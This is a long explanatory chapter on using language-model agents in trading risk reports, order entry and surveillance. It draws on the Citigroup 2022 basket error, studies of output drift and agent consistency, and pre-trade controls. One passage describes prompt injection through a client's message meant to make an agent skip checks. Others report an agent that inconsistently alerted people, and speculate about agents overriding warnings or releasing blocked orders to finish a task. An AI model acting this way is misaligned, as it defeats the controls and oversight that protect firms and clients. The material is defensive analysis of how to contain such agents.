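The assistant answers questions about trading activity, and Nagraj doesn't mention risk reports. But a risk department uses the same kind of data, so the design could be extended to its daily report to managers. Two items in such a report illustrate where the language model's role should end.

One is value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed, with a set probability, over a set period. A one-day 99% VaR of $1 million means the firm expects to lose more than $1 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. A common method applies the market movements from each of the last 500 days, for example, to today's positions and sorts the 500 resulting profits and losses. The 99% VaR is at about the fifth-worst result.

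This calculation requires a pricing model for every option and thousands of revaluations, so it should run in a calculation engine, meaning conventional software that gives the same output for the same input. An agent can still get VaR wrong when the engine's figures are correct. Suppose two desks each have a VaR of $1 million and a manager asks for the combined figure. The query `SELECT SUM(var)` runs without an error and returns $2 million. If the desks' results are independent and normally distributed, the right answer is about $1.41 million, and if the desks hold opposite positions, it is close to zero. The agent needs a tool that sends both desks' positions to the engine for a new calculation, and its instructions should state that VaR figures can't be summed.

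### Explaining a day's profit

The other item is the profit-and-loss explanation, which divides the day's profit or loss among its causes. For example, a desk might hold options on a stock that rises from $50 to $53 during the day, while the stock's implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices imply, falls by two percentage points. The engine has four sensitivities from the start of the day. **Delta** is the change in the portfolio's value for a $1 rise in the stock, here $10,000. **Gamma** is the change in delta for the same rise, here 1,000. **Vega** is the change in the portfolio's value for a one-point rise in implied volatility, here $4,000. **Time decay** is the value the options lose in a day, here $1,200.

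| Cause | Calculation | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 10,000 × 3 | $30,000 |
| Gamma | ½ × 1,000 × 3² | $4,500 |
| Vega | 4,000 × (−2) | −$8,000 |
| Time decay | One day | −$1,200 |
| Total explained | | $25,300 |
| Actual profit | Full revaluation | $26,000 |
| Unexplained | | $700 |

The engine must produce every number in this table, including the simple sums. An agent can write the commentary, for example that the desk gained from the rise in the stock and lost about a quarter as much when volatility fell. (A program can check even that sentence, because 8,000 / 34,500 is 23%.)

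The agent can also investigate the $700. The sensitivities describe the positions at the start of the day, so they leave out anything the desk bought later. A search of the day's executions might show that a trader bought 1,000 shares at $52.30. At the closing price of $53, that trade made 70 cents a share, or $700. Dividends, fees and interest rates are other common causes, and the formula is an approximation that is less accurate for larger price moves.

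An agent that searches long enough will find something that adds up to $700. The commission break in the previous section had the same problem, because an entry can close a gap without being right. Here the engine can run a better test by repeating the explanation with the new trade included. The unexplained amount should then fall to zero in the stock where the trade took place.

The unexplained amount can also be small when the figures contain large errors. An overstatement of $50,000 on one option and an understatement of $49,300 on another would leave the same $700, so the risk department should check individual positions as well as the total. If a whole desk is missing from the data, both the explained and the actual profit leave it out, so the omission creates no unexplained amount.

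### Valid queries, wrong reports

Four common mistakes produce a wrong report even when the query runs without failing. Suppose four desks have positions in the same stock, priced at $53. Desk A is long 40,000 shares (it owns them), desk B is short 15,000 (it has sold borrowed shares), desk C is long 10,000 and desk D is long 5,000. The net position is 40,000 shares, worth $2,120,000. The gross position, which adds long and short positions together, is 70,000 shares.

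| Error | Net shares | Gross shares | Net value | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 70,000 | $2,120,000 | |
| Stale price of $50 | 40,000 | 70,000 | $2,000,000 | The date and time of each price |
| Desk B counted as long | 70,000 | 70,000 | $3,710,000 | Net shares on the prime broker's statement |
| Desk C counted twice | 50,000 | 80,000 | $2,650,000 | Gross shares and the number of rows |
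| Desk D missing | 35,000 | 65,000 | $1,855,000 | A list of the desks that must appear |

The stale price appears when a price feed fails overnight and the query uses the latest price available. Both share totals are still right, so only a check on prices catches the error. The wrong sign can come from a table that stores every quantity as a positive number and puts "buy" or "sell" in another column. This error leaves the gross total unchanged and produces the 70,000 shares in the risk manager's answer above. Double counting often comes from a join, the SQL operation that combines two tables. If desk C belongs to two reporting groups, joining positions to groups returns its rows twice. Desk D may be missing because its file arrived late, or because the person who ran the report lacked permission to see it.

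The figures in the last column are control totals, known values that a report must match before anyone relies on it. They must come from a source other than the query being tested. If a program calculates the expected number of shares with the same faulty join, both numbers will be 50,000. For a proprietary firm, the prime broker's statement is a good outside source, but it usually arrives after the close, too late to confirm a figure at noon.

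A single total is rarely enough to show that a report is complete. If desk D were long 5,000 shares in one account and short 5,000 in another, leaving it out wouldn't change the net position, but it would still be visibly missing from the list of desks.

Bank supervisors have pressed for this kind of discipline for years. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems could not support risk management, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*. AnalystPrep's *Risk Data Aggregation and Reporting Principles* adds that some institutions could not add up their exposures or spot concentrations across business lines. The Committee published its principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239, in January 2013. According to ACT Wiki's *BCBS 239 Standard*, there are 14 principles, and they require accuracy and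 integrity, completeness, timeliness and adaptability when a bank combines its risk data.

In the example above, the missing desk violates completeness, the stale price violates timeliness, and the wrong sign and the double count violate accuracy. An agent most improves adaptability, the ability to answer a new question at short notice. If a large customer defaults at 11 a.m., a manager can immediately ask for the firm's exposure to it instead of waiting for a new dashboard.

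The Basel Committee wrote the principles for the world's largest banks, so a proprietary firm can treat them as advice. Large banks have found them hard to meet. In January 2026, thirteen years after the principles were published, the Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) still described the challenges banks faced in applying them. If a firm connects an agent to poor data, its reports will arrive faster but will still contain that poor data.

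### Whether the same question gets the same answer

A risk manager who asks for the firm's exposure twice expects the same number, unless positions or prices have changed. Language models don't guarantee this. A model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, which should make the output repeatable.

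Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested whether it does. They gave five models three financial tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, and ran each combination 16 times, for 480 runs. The tasks were answering questions from the annual filings of three banks, writing short client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into SQL for a simulated profit-and-loss database. They counted an output as repeated only if the text was identical.

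At temperature zero, two small models (with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the same output in every run on all three tasks. The two mid-sized models gave the same SQL in every run, but the same answers about filings in only 75% and 56% of runs. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs, or two in 16, on every task. SQL was more consistent overall, and four of the five models repeated their queries in every run even at the higher temperature. This result is encouraging for Jefferies' design, in which the model writes SQL and the database supplies the numbers.

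Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work and that larger models are less consistent. The second claim is too strong, since it depends heavily on a single large model. They also cite a different explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, which suggests that the inconsistency is an engineering problem rather than an inherent property of large models.

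The test also checked that SQL results matched known totals to within 5%, a tolerance the researchers took from auditing practice. That is too loose for a position report, where share counts should match exactly. The stale price in the table above causes a 5.7% error, which the check would catch, but if the old price had been $51 instead of $50, the error would have been 3.8% and the report would have passed.

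Newer tests look at agents, which can vary in what they do as well as in what they write. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled each data error three times, it reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. One case was a trade with a negative price. The recorded decision was to quarantine the record in all three runs, yet only the first run called the tool that alerts a person. An evaluator who compared decisions would have seen perfect agreement, while in practice a human would have heard about the problem one time in three. (Even the agreement is uncertain, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the model's decision.)

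More recent models make steadier decisions, but their paths still vary. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 similar cases in July 2026. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% followed the most common path, meaning the same tools, inputs and results. Some of the variation is trivial, such as a reworded explanation to a supervisor, but some affects what the model finds. In one case about a missing security identifier, Claude worded its search of past corrections differently in one of the three runs and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases.

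A fixed procedure removed this variation in a separate reconciliation test in *DFAH-Bench*, where two small models had to call the same four tools in every case. They repeated the calls and the decision exactly across eight runs in 99 of 100 groups. The remaining group dropped out because of formatting failures. For a daily risk report, a firm can go further and take the model out of the calculation. The agent writes the SQL once, a person reviews it, and a scheduler runs the same query every evening. The agent then writes only the commentary, where a change of wording does little harm.

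The firm can't write queries in advance for questions that traders make up during the day, but it can define the terms they use. If the schema store doesn't define "exposure", Claude may report the gross position on Monday and the net position on Tuesday. The assistant should also save each query with its result and a snapshot of the data, or a way to reconstruct one. Live positions change by the second, so if a second run gives a different answer, nobody can tell without the snapshot whether the model or the market caused the difference.

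A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as when a query leaves out desk D every day. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* therefore calls for measuring repeatability and accuracy separately. Khatchadourian demonstrated a related problem by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 completed runs. He removed the same calls from each repetition, and the records still matched one another perfectly. A second log, kept by the software that ran the tools, revealed every deletion.

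### What it costs to check a report

Chris Churchman objects that someone must check every fact in an answer that is 90% right, and this applies more directly to a risk report than to a break. Khatchadourian and Franco quote a similar complaint from the columnist Gene Marks, that verifying AI's work takes up whatever time it saves.

Whether Churchman is right depends on how long a check takes. Suppose a report contains 40 facts and an analyst needs three minutes to find and write each one, so the report takes two hours. An agent drafts it in a minute with four errors. If the analyst can check a fact only by finding it again, checking takes the same two hours and Churchman is right. If each fact links to the database row or calculation behind it, a check might take 30 seconds. The analyst then spends 20 minutes checking and 12 minutes correcting the four errors, and saves almost an hour and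 a half.

In general, let *w* be the time to produce a fact by hand, *v* the time to check one, *e* the share that are wrong and *f* the time to correct an error. The agent saves time if

*v* + *e* × *f* < *w*.

If *w* and *f* are both three minutes, a 90% accurate report saves time as long as checking it takes less than 2.7 minutes. At 99% accuracy, the limit rises only to 2.97 minutes. While people still check everything, speeding up the checks can therefore save much more time than making the model more accurate.

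Goldman seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Wallstreetcn reports that the bank wants every important statement from Marquee AI, its assistant for research and market analysis, to be traceable to a research document, a trading desk's comment or a calculation that an auditor can repeat. A list of links at the end wouldn't be enough, because each claim needs its own evidence. Churchman's reason is that facts and guesses go through the same "sausage machine" once they enter a model's working text, and the model can't tell them apart afterwards. In a stress test, the system wrote that it was better at sounding rigorous than at being rigorous, according to a second Wallstreetcn article. In August 2026, only Goldman's staff could use Marquee AI.

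Control totals make checking even faster, because the facts in a risk report depend on one another. If 34 of the 40 facts come from the same positions and prices, a few totals can test them all together in seconds. The analyst can then spend three minutes on each of the other six, which are statements about causes, such as why $700 was unexplained. Churchman's objection remains strongest for those six, since no total can confirm an explanation of the market.

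Accuracy matters a great deal if the firm wants to stop checking the reports. If errors are independent and each fact is right 90% of the time, a report of 40 facts has no errors only 1.5% of the time. This rises to 67% if each fact is right 99% of the time, and to 96% at 99.9%. To compare the assistant fairly with the analysts who write the report today, a firm also needs to know the analysts' error rate, which few firms have measured.

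The analyst also has to know enough to notice an error. HCAMag's *Goldman Sachs partner unveils 'real danger' in working with AI* quotes Churchman's warning about "cognitive atrophy" among people who hand their reasoning to a model. Someone who has never prepared a profit explanation by hand may not see that a vega loss is impossible on a day when the desk was long volatility and volatility rose. If junior staff prepared the report themselves one day a month, they would keep the skill and produce an independent version for comparison.

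Lloyd Blankfein, Goldman's former chief executive, told an interviewer that the trouble with AI is that "we don't have the ability to test whether it's right or not", as Fortune (2026) reports. A risk report is easier to test than most AI output because it can be compared with the existing report. According to Fortune, Blankfein recalled that Goldman used to run old and new systems side by side for years before switching.

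The statistics support his timescale of years. If an agent's report matches the existing one on *n* days without an error, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Sixty clean days, about three months of trading, show only that fewer than 5% of reports are wrong. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes 300 clean days, more than a trading year, and the count starts again whenever the supplier replaces the model. A firm that has kept daily snapshots can shorten the wait by running the new model on 300 past days and comparing its reports with the ones people approved at the time. It would still need some weeks of live running, because archived data rarely include the late files and failed price feeds that cause the stale prices and missing desks.

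## Entering and changing orders: Citigroup's mistaken basket of May 2022

Unlike a wrong risk report, which does no damage until someone acts on it, a wrong order can reach an exchange within seconds. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's broker-dealer in London, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but mistakenly created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and the firm lost $48 million.

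No LLM agent was involved, but the case shows which controls work when whoever enters an order makes a serious mistake, and an agent can make the same kind of mistake. Two British regulators investigated and fined Citigroup. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets, fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it £33.9 million. Both amounts are after a 30% discount for settling, and the firm did not dispute the FCA's findings.

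### One number in the wrong field

On the morning of the error, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in those shares, so its trader set out to sell a basket of European ones as a hedge. One of the two tools for building baskets was down, and the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

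PTE accepts a basket's size either in dollars or in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. At $7,684.40 a unit, that comes to about $446 billion (the regulators give $444 billion), spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader then checked the size, which appeared correct. One field on the screen multiplies the units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million would expect to see. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader looked only at this one. An agent that compared the same field with its instructions would also have found a match. PTE should have shown an error when the price was missing.

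### What stopped the orders

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks cancel | 58 | $248 billion |
| Execution system refuses | 7 | $7 billion |
| Execution system suspends after trading begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold, from 283 of the orders | | $1.4 billion |

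A hard block cancels an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block only displays a warning. PTE had hard blocks for any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so the dollar limit was about 12,000 times the average intended order. Most of the mistaken orders, which averaged $1.27 billion, passed the hard blocks.

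A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013 but never extended it to London. The firm also had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume for orders sent directly to exchanges, but it did not apply this limit to orders sent through CitiSmart, its algorithmic execution system, which the trader used. The FCA concluded that the volume limit would also have cancelled every order.

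CitiSmart rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets, and began to trade the other 284. Its algorithm spread each order over the rest of the day, so it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in just under 14 minutes. This slow pace gave other controls time to suspend 242 orders, mostly for sending messages too quickly.

One of these controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. With the threshold at 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

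At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting a long position of $1.075 billion, and saw a short position of $800 million that was growing. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. By then an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4%, although it recovered quickly.

Within two weeks, Citigroup set a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million, added the missing volume limit and restored the 5% threshold. These changes would stop a repeat, but $4 billion is 69 times what the trader wanted to sell. A fixed limit has to allow the largest legitimate order the desk sends, so an order ten times too large can pass. A tighter check compares the order with the instruction behind it. If the intended amount of $58 million had been in a record that software could read, a program would have found that the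 order was more than 7,000 times too big.

### 711 warnings in one box

At 08:56, PTE warned the trader with a box containing 711 messages, of which the first 18 were visible. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down.

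The most useful message, at the bottom of the list, warned that the basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value. The warning contained no figure because PTE could not calculate the total without the missing price. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that did show the remaining total, about $196 billion.

All 711 messages had the same cause, and a single line showing the basket's value beside the desk's limit would have been harder to miss. Staff who see long lists of harmless warnings learn to dismiss them, a habit known as warning fatigue. An agent could read all 711 messages in seconds but might still override them, because that is the quickest way to complete its task, the hedge. A firm can prevent this by making every soft block a hard one for agents, so that only a person can release the order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its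 annual guidance to brokers, recommends training traders on when to release a blocked order.

The firm's monitoring also worked poorly. CitiSmart produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched them was on leave and had handed the task over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly served outside clients. That desk did not escalate the alerts. While the market fell, its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out why. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

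An agent that only reads alerts could have helped by reporting that all 284 came from one trader, though a simple counting rule could have done the same. The firm was selling about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so an alarm at 08:58 could have prevented most of the sales. But the team that watches these alerts can also release suspended orders. An agent with the same power might review the 242 suspensions one at a time and release orders that looked reasonable on their own. A firm should therefore let the agent investigate suspensions but not give it a tool to lift them.

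### The messages that carry an order

Citigroup's basket passed from PTE to CitiSmart, which cut each large "parent" order into small "child" orders, and then to a router that sent these to exchanges. Firms commonly use FIX messages for such steps. A FIX message is a list of numbered fields. Here is the core of an order to buy 50,000 shares of an invented company at no more than $20:

```
35=D | 11=A1047 | 55=XYZ | 54=1 | 38=50000 | 40=2 | 44=20.00
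```

Field 35 gives the type of message, and D means a new order. Field 11 is an identifier that the sender chooses. The remaining fields give the stock, the side (1 for buy), the quantity, the order type (2 for an order with a price limit) and the price.

| Message | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New order | D | Places an order |
| Cancel/replace request | G | Changes the quantity or price of an open order |
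| Cancel request | F | Cancels whatever has not yet traded |
| Status request | H | Asks for the order's current state |
| Execution report | 8 | Reports that an order is accepted, rejected, changed, cancelled or executed |

An execution report shows how many shares have traded so far and how many remain. Changing an order is more error-prone than placing one because the quantity in a cancel/replace request is the new total, including shares that have already traded. Suppose the firm has bought 20,000 of the 50,000 shares and the client writes "make it 40". If the client means 40,000 in total, the quantity should be 40,000 and the firm will buy 20,000 more. If the client means another 40,000, the quantity should be 60,000.

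The order can also trade while a request is on its way. If an agent sends a request to cancel the remaining 30,000 shares, 10,000 of them may trade before the request reaches the exchange. The agent should treat the order as open until an execution report confirms the cancellation.

### When a request times out

Suppose an agent calls a tool to place the order for 50,000 shares, and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The agent receives an error and tries again. If the first order arrived, the firm has two orders and may buy 100,000 shares, $1 million more than the client wanted. A limit on order size won't block the second order, because each order is for the correct amount.

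If a firm sends 2,000 orders a day, one request in 1,000 times out, and half of the timed-out orders arrived anyway, retrying without checking would create one duplicate a day. FIX connections number their messages so that either side can spot a gap and request a repeat, but this doesn't prevent the duplicate, because the agent's retry is a new message with a new number and looks like a second genuine order.

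The remedy is to check the order's state before trying again and to reuse its identifier. Ordinary software, not the model, should assign the identifier (A1047 in the example) and save it before sending anything. After a timeout, the tool sends a status request. If the order is open or has traded, the tool does not resend it. If the exchange rejected the order, the agent looks for the reason. If the exchange has no record of the order, the tool sends it again under the same identifier.

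That last case needs both precautions because the original order may still be waiting in a queue and arrive after the status check. The exchange can then reject the later copy only if both copies carry the same identifier. This protection is limited because the standard requires identifiers to be unique only within a trading day, and not every recipient checks them. A firm should test whether each broker and exchange it uses rejects duplicates.

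Reusing identifiers doesn't prevent a duplicate if the agent restarts, rereads the client's message and creates a new order from it. The software should therefore also record which message each order came from and allow only one order per message unless a person approves another. The client may want 50,000 more, so an apparent duplicate should be queried rather than silently deleted.

### Pre-trade controls and who must control them

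No single control catches every kind of wrong order.

| Control | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Shares or value against a maximum or the stock's usual volume | A wrong order below the limit |
| Price | The order's price against the market price | Too many shares at a fair price |
| Credit or capital | Total exposure against a limit for the customer or desk | Small errors |
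| Rate | Orders sent in a short period | One enormous order |

A kill switch, the last resort, cancels a desk's or a program's open orders and blocks new ones, but it cannot undo trades. It suits a runaway program such as Knight Capital's in 2012, which kept sending large numbers of unintended orders.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers in the United States to have most of these controls. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange for themselves as well as those that give customers access. The controls must be automatic and act before the trade, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. They must block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*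 (2010) adds that firms must block trading in securities that the broker or customer may not trade, let only authorised people use the systems, and send execution reports to surveillance staff immediately.

The rule, in the text that Nasdaq reproduces, also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception: a broker may assign specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, if the customer is better placed to apply them and isn't trading for its own account. Brokers may use another company's software, but they must keep exclusive control of it and investigate how it works.

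The SEC wrote this rule long before agents existed, but it fairly clearly implies that a model's tendency to refuse strange orders cannot count as one of the required controls, because the model's supplier can change that tendency overnight. The limits need to be in software that the broker controls, and an agent should have its own login, with no permission to change them.

Firms need to stop even people from changing limits too freely. The PRA found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum-size control in another system 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. FINRA suggests automatically reversing temporary changes to credit limits, and doing the same with Citigroup's 15% threshold would have returned it to 5% long before May 2022. FINRA has also found brokers that left certain order types out of price checks. Citigroup's volume limit had a similar gap,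 because it covered one route but not the other. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year and document what they reviewed.

The PRA criticised Citigroup for never testing how an order flowed through several systems in sequence. Testing each system separately is not enough, so a firm that adds an agent should use a test environment to send deliberately wrong orders from the point where the agent enters them and see where each one stops.

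### What agents do with orders in 2026

Firms have started to use agents around the order path, mostly in supporting roles. Nearly half of the firms in one survey have generative AI in production (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*). Agent features are becoming common in the industry's workflow tools (Graham, 2026, *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*). Large US banks are giving agents tasks in trading and treasury (Almazora, 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*).

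**Investigating rejected orders.** In *Leading the Last Human-Only Trading Desk*, Roger Burkhardt, head of AI at the broker technology supplier Broadridge, describes traders using agents when an algorithm's orders suddenly start being rejected. The agents check several possible causes at once, such as news about the company, a jump in volatility or a client's typing error. Burkhardt gives no measurements, but the task suits an agent because it is mainly searching.

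Resending the order is far more dangerous. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. According to the PRA, the execution desk saw only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and sent them back. The larger one, for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction without the matching sale. It pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The desk had correctly identified why the order was rejected, and an agent given the same single alert could easily have done the same thing. It would need to search for related orders before proposing a fix.

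An agent can turn a client's chat message into the fields of an order for a trader to approve. In the message "buy 50k XYZ, limit 20, over the day", "50k" could mean 50,000 shares, worth $1 million at the limit price, or $50,000, which would buy only 2,500 shares. The same confusion between quantity and value caused Citigroup's error. The approval screen should show the client's original words, the number of shares and the total value, calculated from a price that the software has checked is current.

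**Suggesting routes.** An agent might point out that one exchange has been rejecting orders all morning, or that an order is too large to execute quickly. Burkhardt would leave execution to deterministic engines because it has to be fast, repeatable and explainable. An agent could recommend settings for those engines, and a person would make the decision.

### Instructions hidden in a client's message

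A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in that material to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a client's message or an attached document might contain a fake instruction from the broker to skip a check.

Order entry makes this hard to prevent because the agent is supposed to follow part of the message, whereas an agent summarising a news article can ignore any instructions in it. The firm can instead restrict what the message can influence. The model fills in the stock, side, quantity and price, while ordinary software takes the client's account from the login and applies the limits. A successful attack can then produce a wrong draft order but cannot assign it to another client's account or remove the approval gate.

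*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a benchmark in which such attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 27–30% of the time against two models from OpenAI and Google. All three models are now several versions old, and the benchmark didn't involve trading. But even at 10.7%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

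### Models that trade on false news

A false message can do harm even if it contains no instruction. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for agents that decide what to trade, and inspected the code for the seven that had released it. None of the seven enforced a position limit or a loss limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and an automatic stop-loss, but the released code has neither. These are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, so the missing limits have harmed nobody yet. A firm that connected one to a live account would have to add its own limits. In the wider literature, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Trading* that only 47 of 80 systems reported how their decisions became executed trades.

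Wang and Saxena then gave three models a position of 300 shares and an invented, unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. The models could only buy, sell or hold, so they could not look for a second source, but they could have held.

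The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including a false message that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Luna nearly always held and usually wrote that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the message named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the researchers changed the name to "the President". Gemini had apparently recognised the hoax from Obama's name, which would not help it with a new hoax.

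To test how a market would respond if many agents reacted together, the researchers built a simulation in which the agents sold as often as the real models had. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run, and the average low was about 9.6% below the starting price. This result depends on the agents acting at nearly the same time. When each agent instead made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs, though with 600 agents it crashed in 97%.

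A rule outside the model that froze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall worked well. It reduced the average drop to 1.1%, though it also halted the Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. A simulated version of US exchanges' trading pause never started in the main runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the price fell too gradually.

In the simulation, limits that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss reduced the damage. Stop-losses that sold the agent's position at the same threshold made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds. A firm that runs the same agent for many accounts should therefore set its limits to halt the agent and let a person decide what to do with its position.

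### Traders and vendors

Traders doubt that agents will take over order entry soon. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they cite the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in keeping their jobs, and Broadridge has an interest in selling software, but Burkhardt agrees with the traders that language models should not control execution. They disagree about how much of the surrounding work will remain.

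Some managers expect larger changes. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a markets executive asks whether a firm would rather have ten traders, or eight agents with an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise them. If each agent placed 100 orders a day, a risk manager who spent three minutes on each order would need 40 hours to check one day's orders. According to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that human review of each action was unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading, and that the Bank was considering kill switches and circuit breakers.

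Those tools can contain a disaster, but they won't catch an order for 5,000 shares that should have been for 500. Such an order is too small to trigger a limit, and the risk manager has no time to read it. A firm that wanted to remove the traders would need another way to compare each order with what the client asked for, such as sending the client a confirmation of the quantity and value before the order goes to the exchange.

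## Watching for rule breaches: the ReguSim experiment

Pre-trade controls check orders one at a time, but market abuse often consists of orders that would each pass. A trader who places twenty ordinary orders and cancels nineteen may be following a moving price or deceiving other traders. Compliance staff look for such patterns afterwards in the records of orders, cancellations and trades, which is called trade surveillance. Ruppert lists trade surveillance among the tasks for which FINRA's members are exploring agents.

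### What abuse looks like in order data

**Spoofing** means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before they execute. Suppose a stock trades at about $20.00 and account A wants to sell 500 shares for slightly more.

| Time | Account A |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Offers 500 shares at $20.05 |
| 10:00:02 | Places orders to buy 20,000 shares at $19.98 |
| 10:00:05 | Sells the 500 shares at $20.05 |
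| 10:00:06 | Cancels the orders to buy 20,000 |

Other traders saw strong demand and paid more. Account A made an extra $25, and a program can repeat the trick hundreds of times a day. The clues are a large order cancelled soon after it is placed and a small trade on the opposite side. They don't prove an offence, because the offence depends on what the trader intended, and honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices change.

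**Wash trading** means trading with oneself to make a market look busy. Suppose account B sells 500 shares to account C and buys them back two minutes later. The exchange reports a volume of 1,000 shares, although neither account's holding has changed. If one person owns both accounts, this is a wash trade, but the order data may not identify the owners.

A **restricted-share sale** looks like any other sale. In mainland China, for example, investors cannot sell shares on the day they buy them, so someone who holds 900 shares, 100 of them bought that morning, can sell only 800 that day. An order to sell all 900 breaks the rule, but a monitor can detect this only if it has the record of the morning's purchase.

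### From alert to decision

Surveillance software turns these clues into rules with thresholds. A spoofing rule might raise an alert when an account cancels an order ten times its usual size within five seconds of trading on the other side. Lowering the size threshold catches more spoofers but also flags more honest traders. After an alert, an analyst collects the surrounding orders, the market prices and the trader's messages. The analyst either closes the alert with a written reason or escalates it to an investigator, who may report the trader to a regulator.

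Collecting the evidence takes much of the time, and Deutsche Bank has built agents to do it. *AI layoff bubble* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) describes the bank's system, dbSherpa, which runs on Google's Gemini models. When an alert appears, one agent gathers the data and another writes a commentary. A "critic" agent questions the draft several times before an analyst sees it. Ordinary software handles tasks with a fixed answer, such as arithmetic. The analyst still closes or escalates the alert, so the agents work at the propose level.

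A bank would need cases with known answers to measure how often such commentary is right, but these are rare in real trading. For example, an analyst may have missed a real offence and closed the alert.

### ReguSim's market and traders

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an invented market. It tested language models as traders who must obey rules and as monitors who must spot abuse. The main runs, in late September and early October 2026, used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

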